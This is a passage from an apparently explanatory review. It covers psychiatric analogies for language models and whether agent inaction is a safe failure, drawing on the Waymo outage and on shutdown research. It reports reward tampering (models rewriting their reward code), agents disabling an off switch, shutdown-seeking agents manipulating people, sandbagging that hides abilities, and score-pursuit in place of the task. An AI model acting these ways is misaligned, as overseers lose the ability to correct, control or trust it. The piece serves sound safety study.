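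Schulz and Scheuber argue that only construct validity is much use for language models. A model's resemblance to depressed people means little when it was trained on thousands of descriptions of them. Response to treatment is also a poor test, because drugs have no machine counterpart and a relaxation exercise in text form is one more description for the model to follow. Construct validity requires showing that the cause carries the same information as in humans, for example that one's actions make no difference, and that the same computation leads from it to the behaviour.

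### Showing that the history caused the change

In 1958 Connell described 42 patients whose psychosis after taking amphetamine looked just like paranoid schizophrenia. Diagnostic manuals now distinguish a drug-induced disorder from an independent one partly by whether the symptoms outlast intoxication and withdrawal.

The *cause criterion* applies this reasoning to machines. It requires researchers to compare the machine with an identical copy that did not have the same history, which is impossible with a patient. They must also show whether the machine lost an ability or still has it but behaves differently, and record whether the change persists in a new conversation with nothing carried over. A change in the model's weights would persist. If a model answers gloomily only because it has just read a sad story, its weights are the same as before and the gloom does not carry over.

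### Extrapolation from text

In clinical neuropsychology, a low score on a memory test can come from poor concentration or deliberate failure as well as from poor memory. One way to detect deliberate failure is a recognition test with two options per question. Someone who remembered nothing and guessed on 50 such questions would get 15 or fewer right only about 0.3% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them.

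The *alternatives criterion* likewise requires researchers to rule out other explanations of a machine's behaviour, each with its own test. For language models, the most important alternative is extrapolation from training text. That text includes questionnaires, psychiatry textbooks and patients' own accounts, so a model can continue a story about trauma with the answers an anxious person would give, even if nothing in the model works like anxiety. This explanation does not apply to studies of helplessness in rats, because rats do not learn from text.

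Schulz and Scheuber propose two tests. The first, a *forecast*, applies to changes that come from text in the conversation. At least two models from other developers read the same text and predict how it will affect a person and a language model. If they correctly predict the direction and size of the result, the experiment can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text. The state may still be present, because a model that had it would give the same answers. If the forecasts miss a result that holds up in repeated runs, researchers have a reason to look inside the model for the cause.

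Forecasters cannot read a change in a model's weights, so the second test uses a *told copy*, which is the model before training, with the training examples or a description of the training history in its conversation. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, reading this material was enough to produce the change. If it behaves differently, even though it can use such descriptions in other tasks, then training had an effect that reading could not produce.

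Even then, training may have strengthened a character that the model learned from text, such as a discouraged employee. Steering has a similar problem. In Berg and Kaiser's rereading experiment, extrapolation from the visible text could not explain the effect, but the steering pattern came from emotional texts, so it might have introduced such a character.

### Forecasting the GPT-4 anxiety study

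In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. With no other text, it scored 30.8, which would indicate little or no anxiety in a person. After stories of traumatic events, such as an ambush or a car accident, it averaged 67.8, far into the range for high anxiety. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the average was 44.4. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor for these scores, but they describe the exercises as a possible way to manage a model's emotional states.

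Schulz and Scheuber asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B what a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted the direction and size of the rise and fall in scores. The published result therefore doesn't favor an anxiety-like state over extrapolation as an explanation.

The forecasts were less accurate for individual stories and exercises. They also missed one effect that Schulz and Scheuber found when they repeated the experiment, an unusually large fall in Claude Sonnet 4.5's own score after the relaxation texts. The forecasting models' responses indicated no knowledge of the study, but its results could still have influenced the forecasts through training, even if the models could not recall the study. Schulz and Scheuber have tried the method on only this published study.

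Questionnaires can also miss a state that is present. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments that added a "pain" pattern to the internal activity of Llama and Qwen models. The models never named pain when asked about their state, although a simple classifier could detect the pattern. After being trained to report such patterns, they named the right one every time. A model's failure to report a state is therefore as hard to interpret as a high anxiety score.

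Training can produce more lasting changes than a story can. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained on depression-like choices, such as withdrawal and inaction, also wrote about fatigue, failure and hopelessness in unrelated contexts. It argues that this is more than role-play because it does not depend on any one instruction. But people who withdraw often write hopelessly, so the models could have learned from ordinary text that the two go together. Comparing them with a copy that read the same choices without being trained on them would help to test this. Suppressing any character that the training had strengthened would test the role-play explanation more directly.

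### Language models as experimental patients

Wekenborg and colleagues (2026) argue that language models are useful subjects for psychiatric research. TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026) summarises their study, in which standard texts induced seven states, including sadness, anxiety and stress, in six models. A mindfulness exercise reduced the models' ratings of these states. After a text meant to induce sadness, a model completed sentences more negatively, as depressed people tend to.

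In Nautilus' *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026), Wekenborg compares language models to a mouse with a disabled gene. The mouse may show something like borderline personality disorder. Nobody would say it has the disorder, but researchers can use it to study how treatments affect that behaviour. Wekenborg accepts that the models may recognise the study design and respond to fit it, but points out that their output changes either way. Researchers might eventually have to show that a new therapy works on language models before they test it on people.

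Independent experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* (2026) consider the study a sound first step. The researchers repeated each condition five times and showed that a neutral text lowered the models' emotion ratings much less than the exercise did. However, they measured negative sentence completions in only one model, and sadness, anger and disgust did not return to their starting levels. Schulz and Scheuber add that the exercise also cut ratings by more than half in models with no induced state. It may therefore lower any rating that follows it, whether or not there is a state to relieve.

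Wekenborg also asks why a model with so much human knowledge couldn't predict how a depressed person would react to a treatment. This is a good argument for using language models to forecast trial results, which researchers can then check against real patients. It does not support the comparison with mice, because a mouse is useful only if its body or brain responds as a patient's would. A model could predict a treatment's effect from published studies but fail to predict the effect of a treatment unlike any in those studies.

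### Telling one theory from another

A change in a machine that passes all these tests might still match a different human process from the one researchers have in mind. Shock experiments could not settle whether animals learn helplessness or learn control until Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could end their shocks. The *correspondence criterion* requires a test of this kind, one where rival theories predict different results.

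Schulz and Scheuber work through an example from obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients in one experiment kept responding for rewards that had become worthless more often than healthy people did. Either the patients were poor at choosing actions based on their outcomes, or their habits were too strong. Researchers could train one copy of an agent briefly and another at length, make the reward worthless, and see which explanation's predictions hold.

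| Theory | Which copies keep responding | Knowledge of what each action earns | After silencing the link from cue to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Both | Impaired | The agent keeps responding |
| Excess habit | Only the copy trained at length | Intact | The agent stops |

The last column is the most informative for a language model, because the model could produce the other results by imitating what people have written about habits. Nobody has run this experiment. A match would show that one theory's mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour in that agent. Finding out whether the same mechanism operates in patients would still require research with patients.

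### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber applied the three criteria to 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them, and found that no study met all three.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted by the study's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Alternatives | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

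The alternatives criterion did not apply to one study. Most studies compared the machine with an identical copy but recorded only questionnaire scores or other outputs. No study of text-trained models used a forecast or a told copy to rule out extrapolation. In 12 of the 13 contradicted cases, a description, an instruction or a change in the input was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect.

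Only three studies compared rival theories, and none did so conclusively. One, on disorganised speech in psychosis, found that neither of two theories fitted alone. Chalmers and colleagues compared weakened connections with theories about reward, but they counted symptoms afterwards instead of deriving each theory's predictions first. The third, Schulz's own experiment with yoked language models, *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, had no told copy.

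Simple learning agents have one advantage over language models here, because they are not trained on text from which they could extrapolate. Studies of these agents have other gaps. For example, Shahid's study did not include identical agents trained without the punishing zone.

The exact counts are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the studies using rules that Schulz and Scheuber wrote, and GPT-6 Astra rated them independently. The two models placed 41 of the 43 studies in the same overall class but agreed less on the alternatives criterion. No person checked the ratings, and the models could have made the same mistakes because they followed the same rules.

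The standard is also strict. A result that forecasters predict does not count in a theory's favour, even if the theory is right, and nobody has measured how often this rule rejects a true match. The rule most disadvantages well-known theories of depression, because the models' training text includes those theories' predictions. Passing would usually require changing one internal component without disturbing the others, which is rarely possible in current language models. The audit therefore shows that a shared process is unproven, but does not rule one out.

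### States that work like pleasure and pain

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, asks a related question about *functional valence*, meaning internal states that function as pleasant or unpleasant feelings do, whether or not anything is conscious of them. Williams reviews three studies, including Anthropic's work on emotion concepts. All three found internal patterns that distinguish good from bad, vary in strength and respond predictably to events. But beliefs, preferences or a role-played character could also have these properties, so Williams looks for four signs that are more specific.

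Unpleasant feelings motivate animals to end them, either by changing the situation or by dulling the feeling, as a painkiller does. Ren and colleagues gave models a tool for ending conversations, and the models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they rated as less happy. The models may have learned that some topics are inappropriate, which would affect both their ratings and their use of the tool. None of the three studies tested whether models act to change their own internal states. Berg and Kaiser's experiment, in which a model removed negative steering, comes closer to testing this.

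Han and colleagues trained a model in a maze and found an internal pattern that separated good outcomes from bad ones. Steering the model towards the bad end made it express doubt about its reasoning and refuse more requests, and lowered its confidence in its answers. This looks somewhat like depressive pessimism. But a calm chess player can know that a game is going badly without feeling bad about it, and Williams points out that the model's pattern may likewise only track progress towards a goal.

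Another sign is a common scale for comparing unlike options, such as food and rest. The best evidence for such a scale comes from a later study by Gilg and colleagues, who changed which task a model chose by steering along a "preference" direction. But removing that direction hardly affected the model's ordinary choices, and steering did not work in a larger model.

The evidence that such states belong to the model itself is weaker. Anthropic found that the same patterns represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional characters, which suggests beliefs about emotions more than the model's own emotions. The three studies did not test whether the patterns bias attention, memory or judgement as moods do. Wekenborg and colleagues did find more negative sentence completions, but a sad text makes negative words likely even without a mood.

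Williams concludes that the evidence does not establish functional valence in language models and does not rule it out.

### Safety predictions without a psychiatric match

A prediction about what an agent will do can be right even if the agent shares no process with depressed people. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about behaviour need different evidence from claims about the mechanism behind it. A hospital could test whether a model gives up after repeated failures by comparing copies with and without those failures on the same tasks, without knowing whether the model's internal process resembles a patient's.

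Reward-seeking can be studied in the same way. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks in which they could earn reward without doing the work. In a small but measurable share of later tests, the models rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward. This result is a reason for caution in training models, even if the psychiatric theories prove to be of little use.

Claims about behaviour still need careful measurement. When Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of model responses with different automated judges and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

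The mechanism matters when developers want to predict where else a failure will occur or work out how to correct it. Williams notes that a role-played state can do as much damage as a genuine one but may have different triggers and remedies. If a model gives up because it is playing a discouraged character, a different prompt may be enough to restore its effort. Prasad's anxious agents were not playing a character, and most of them needed new experience instead.

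## Whether inaction is a safe way for an agent to fail

An agent that stops acting does no new damage. It doesn't delete files or spend money. People can usually see that work has stopped, and they can switch the agent off without resistance. Inaction therefore looks less dangerous than erratic behaviour or reward-seeking.

Doing nothing is also sometimes correct, and agents can be bad at it. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on requests to fix bugs that did not exist. The model correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at the lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Changing the prompt helped more, which suggests that agents need to be told that making no changes is acceptable.

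### Inaction as the baseline for harm

Researchers who want agents to avoid side effects often measure harm against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

total = task reward − w × deviation from the baseline

The weight w scales the penalty for side effects. One measure of deviation, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. If half of all states contain an intact vase, breaking the vase puts that half out of reach, so the deviation is 0.5. With w = 10, the agent loses 5 points for breaking the vase, so it will walk around the vase if the detour would lose it fewer than 5 points.

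If w is too large, the penalty stops the agent from acting. Suppose making an omelette is worth 4 points after subtracting the effort, and breaking the eggs puts a tenth of all states out of reach. The agent cooks when w = 10, because the penalty is only 1 point, but does nothing when w = 50, because the penalty is 5 points.

The baseline can also cause unwanted behavior. In one simulated task, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, where it would otherwise have broken. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase was broken in the baseline. A *stepwise* baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Doing nothing then never carries a penalty, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) gives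 this as a reason for choosing the stepwise baseline.

Doing nothing can cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the agent does nothing. If the agent is penalized only for effects that inaction would have avoided, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

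A side-effect penalty doesn't guarantee that people can switch the agent off. In one simulated task, some agents that lost points only for reducing their future options disabled the off switch, while agents that lost points for any change in their options left it alone.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this work by replacing the fixed weight with one that adjusts during use, and it guarantees a limit on the rate of violations. This makes the choice of w less arbitrary, but a limit on harmful actions does not by itself limit how many necessary actions an agent omits.

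Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a different baseline, the value that people would get if nobody deployed the agent. They define any result below this baseline as harmful, and measure the harm as a share of the difference between the baseline and the value of a world unrelated to human preferences, such as a random arrangement of things. If the baseline is worth 100 and the unrelated world 0, a broken vase that reduces the value to 99 is a loss of 1%, and a result of 40 is a loss of 60%.

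An idle agent is equivalent to having no agent only if nobody depends on it. Once people have handed it a task, it can be worse, because nobody else is doing the work and the agent may be in the way.

### Agents that defer or seek shutdown

An agent that doubts its own judgement could ask for help instead of doing nothing. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that judges each plan by its worst result among the models of the world it considers plausible. Such an agent would explore very little, so it can defer to a mentor, who then chooses the action. It defers when:

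X > Y + Z

X is the value the agent expects from following the mentor, Y is the worst-case value of its own best plan, and Z is a random positive margin. The agent also defers to the mentor whenever Y is 0.

Suppose the agent's best plan earns 8, 6 or 1 points under three plausible models, so Y, the lowest of these, is 1. If X is 5 and Z is 2, the agent defers to the mentor. If the results of the mentor's actions later rule out the worst model, Y rises to 6 and the agent acts alone. The pessimist in the robber task never gets such evidence. Deferring solves this problem, but only if a competent mentor is available in time.

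Another approach is to make an agent want to stop. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested doing this with negative rewards. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Designers could then grant shutdown in return for useful work.

Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits of giving an agent the goal of being shut down. Designers could potentially train this goal with reinforcement learning. The agent would have less reason to protect itself or gather resources, which help with many other goals. And an agent that became able to escape its restrictions would probably use that ability to shut itself down, which would warn people about its capabilities.

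The main objection to a shutdown-seeking agent is that it might manipulate people into shutting it down, or do damage to make them want to. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a shutdown worth 1 point has a discounted value of 0.12 if it takes 20 steps of honest work, but 0.73 if a false alarm brings it about in three. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this objection. Even so, a shutdown-seeking agent works toward its goal rather than staying passive, and its safety depends on which route to shutdown is easiest.

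Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. Thornley proves that agents that meet some conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent or cause the press. For example, an agent that expects 5 points from continuing and 4 from shutting down has a reason to prevent the press. If it expects 6 points from shutting down, it has a reason to cause the press.

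One proposed solution is to train agents to be neutral about how long they run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that this can greatly reduce performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or 10 if it extends the run. An ordinary agent collects 10, while a neutral agent that chooses each length half the time averages 5.5. The loss has no upper limit, because the longer run could offer any number of coins.

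### Cars that waited for an answer

A power cut in San Francisco showed what can happen when the mentor is busy. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire left nearly a third of the city without electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop. They sometimes also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

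Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that, from about 5 p.m., there were far more requests than usual and answers took longer. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and the rest when someone retrieved it.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 such retrievals. It also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA describes more than 1,500 stalled cars, but this appears to be the number of stops, not cars, since far fewer cars were in the area.

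The total includes ordinary waits in traffic as well as failures, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The harm is hard to estimate because the company declined to tell city supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, the cars hardly wait, but if 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five every minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait almost 14 minutes. Stationary cars can also block other cars, which may then need help.

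Waymo had designed the cars to wait, so they had not lost motivation. The incident is still evidence that inaction can do harm, whatever its cause, and that many agents can easily stop at once. On 31 March 2026, over a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze in Wuhan, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). A suspected system failure had triggered safety stops, and there were minor collisions but no injuries (Caixin Global, 2026). A backup that can rescue only one car at a time is of little use in a failure of that size.

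### When a stop counts as safe

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car can reach this condition by leaving traffic, returning to a depot, or stopping in its lane. Because the definition concerns crashes, a stopped car could meet it while blocking an ambulance.

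In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard. Smith says a car that pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not should arguably count as level 3 automation, which relies on a person to take over. Waymo's cars would otherwise be level 4, which requires a car to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

Rules on reporting can have the same gap. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS* (2026) noted that the text of United Nations rules for automated driving required manufacturers to report a car's failure to reach this condition when necessary, but not a successful stop in an unsafe place. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its rules for driverless vehicles that June.

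### Comparing the harm

Whether doing nothing is safer than acting badly depends on how much harm each omission does. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day. If it keeps acting while impaired, it takes every necessary action but makes a mistake on 1% of decisions, and each mistake does 5 units of harm. If it does nothing, it avoids these mistakes but omits a necessary action on 2% of decisions. The table also includes an agent that abandons its task to pursue the score and makes as many mistakes as the impaired one.

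| Behaviour | Daily harm if an omission costs 100 | Daily harm if an omission costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting while impaired | 50 | 50 |
| Standing still | 2,000 | 2 |
| Pursuing the score instead of the task | 2,050 | 52 |

The first two agents do equal harm when the harm from an omission is 2.5. An omission by an agent that sorts old photographs probably does less harm than this, so that agent can safely stop. An omission by one that steers a car or monitors a patient's heart rate probably does more.

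Rare disasters can reverse the result. If one mistake in 1,000 does a million units of harm, the impaired agent causes such a disaster about once every 100 days. This adds an average of 10,000 units of harm a day, so doing nothing is better even when each omission causes 100 units of harm.

The harm from not acting can also change within seconds. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an October 2023 collision in which a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Staying still would have been much safer there, although it delayed an ambulance in San Francisco.

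### Partial and temporary inaction

An agent can give up its task and still act. In the three-option model, for example, the agent with a low estimate of its control mostly pursues the score. Such an agent does harm both by leaving its task undone and by what it does instead.

Inaction can also end suddenly, because it may depend on a narrow difference between values. The agent with low reward gain (k = 0.2) idles 95% of the time at a choice precision of β = 5. If its rewards double, the task becomes worth 0.2 points and the score −0.2, and the agent idles only 24% of the time. Prasad's agents stopped moving at a similarly sharp threshold, and one of Che's models started answering again after a long passive period. Anyone relying on such an agent's passivity for safety would lose that protection without changing the agent's design.

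Passivity can also make an agent harder to correct. If an agent attempts its task on 1% of occasions, a trainer who rewards good attempts needs about 100 occasions to see one attempt. If the network has also lost plasticity, so that each attempt changes it only a fifth as much as usual, the trainer needs about 500 occasions for the same amount of correction. A little extra training may therefore not be enough to repair a passive agent. The operator can still switch it off, and restoring an earlier copy may be quicker than retraining it.

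### What inactivity does not reveal

An idle agent may be unable to do the task, may expect no benefit from trying, or may be withholding effort for some other purpose. All three look the same from outside. Even simpler cases can be ambiguous. Waymo notes that people can't always be certain a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews each stop.

Two interventions could help separate these causes, ideally on a copy of the agent in an isolated test.

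| Cause of inactivity | When forced to attempt the task | When offered a larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot do the task | Fails | Still fails |
| Expects nothing from acting | Often succeeds | May begin to act |
| Withholds effort | May fail deliberately | Depends on what it wants |

Che and colleagues used the first intervention to show that their silent model still knew the answers.

Withheld effort is the hardest cause to detect, because the agent may also be able to control the test result. A test with two-option questions would expose an agent that deliberately picks wrong answers, but an agent that answers at random would look as if it knew nothing. The difference matters for safety because an agent hiding an ability might use it later.

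### How operators respond

People rarely leave a useful agent idle, and trying to get it working can create new risks. Suppose an agent has low reward gain and low belief in control (k and p are both 0.2). At β = 5, it idles 95% of the time. If its operator triples every reward, the task is still worth −1.8 points, but the value of pursuing the score rises from −0.6 to 0.2. The agent then pursues the score 73% of the time and almost never does its task. OpenAI's overly persistent model suggests that this overcorrection is a practical concern.

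Operators can also give an agent more freedom. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment. After the power cut, it changed the software so that cars would cross dark intersections more decisively. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company can now alert its cars to a region-wide outage, so they don't need to contact a remote worker at dark lights.

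This change is sensible if the cars make good decisions on their own, as the thousands of successful crossings suggest they do. But it removes a check, and the right amount of caution is hard to find. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo's cars again caused traffic jams in the city, this time on flooded streets, and the company paused its service. That month Waymo also had to correct the opposite error, too little caution. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that California regulators banned the cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. There is no evidence that the change after the power cut caused these errors.

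Wider permissions are riskier for an agent whose values are wrong. In the harm comparison, suppose that access to more systems raises the harm of each mistake from 5 units to 500. The impaired agent then does 5,000 units of harm a day, more than it would by doing nothing, even if each omission does 100 units of harm.

### A designed stop and learned inertia

Waymo's cars stopped in two ways on the evening of the power cut. Some stood at intersections waiting for answers. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and directed its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in waves. The second kind of stop is much closer to a safe failure, and it has four features that an agent's learned inertia lacks.

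| Feature | Designed stop | Learned inertia |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | A person or a fixed rule starts it for a known reason | It follows from the agent's own values and may end when they change |
| Complete | It ends all of the agent's activity | It may end the task but not pursuit of the score |
| Verified | A separate system checks that the agent has stopped | People infer it from missing work |
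| Handed over | Someone else takes responsibility for the task | The task may remain undone |

A designed stop should also work when the agent has failed. *J3016* describes a failure mitigation strategy, built into the vehicle rather than its driving software, that brings the car to a controlled stop if the software can no longer control it. Handover matters too, because the safety stops in the Wuhan incident left some passengers stranded among moving traffic, even if the stops worked as intended.

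California has begun to require parts of such a system. A 2024 law requires that a remote operator can immobilise a driverless car and that emergency workers can move it or have it moved. Under rules finalised in April 2026, companies must report each time a driverless car stops in an active lane and needs a human driver to move it. The reports include how long the car was stopped, what the company tried first, whether the car blocked emergency services and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time. Before these rules, the state learned of such stops only from social media and the news.

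An operator of other kinds of agents could monitor similar things:

- how often the agent does nothing when a better action is available, judged on tasks with known answers
- what it does while its task is standing still, especially any contact with its scorer, its reward or its monitoring
- how many requests for help are waiting, and for how long (Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases)
- how many agents stop at the same time
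- whether the agent can still do the task when forced to try, and how quickly a copy of it learns from new training
- how long it takes for a person or another system to take over after a stop
- whether harmful actions increase after someone raises its rewards or widens its permissions
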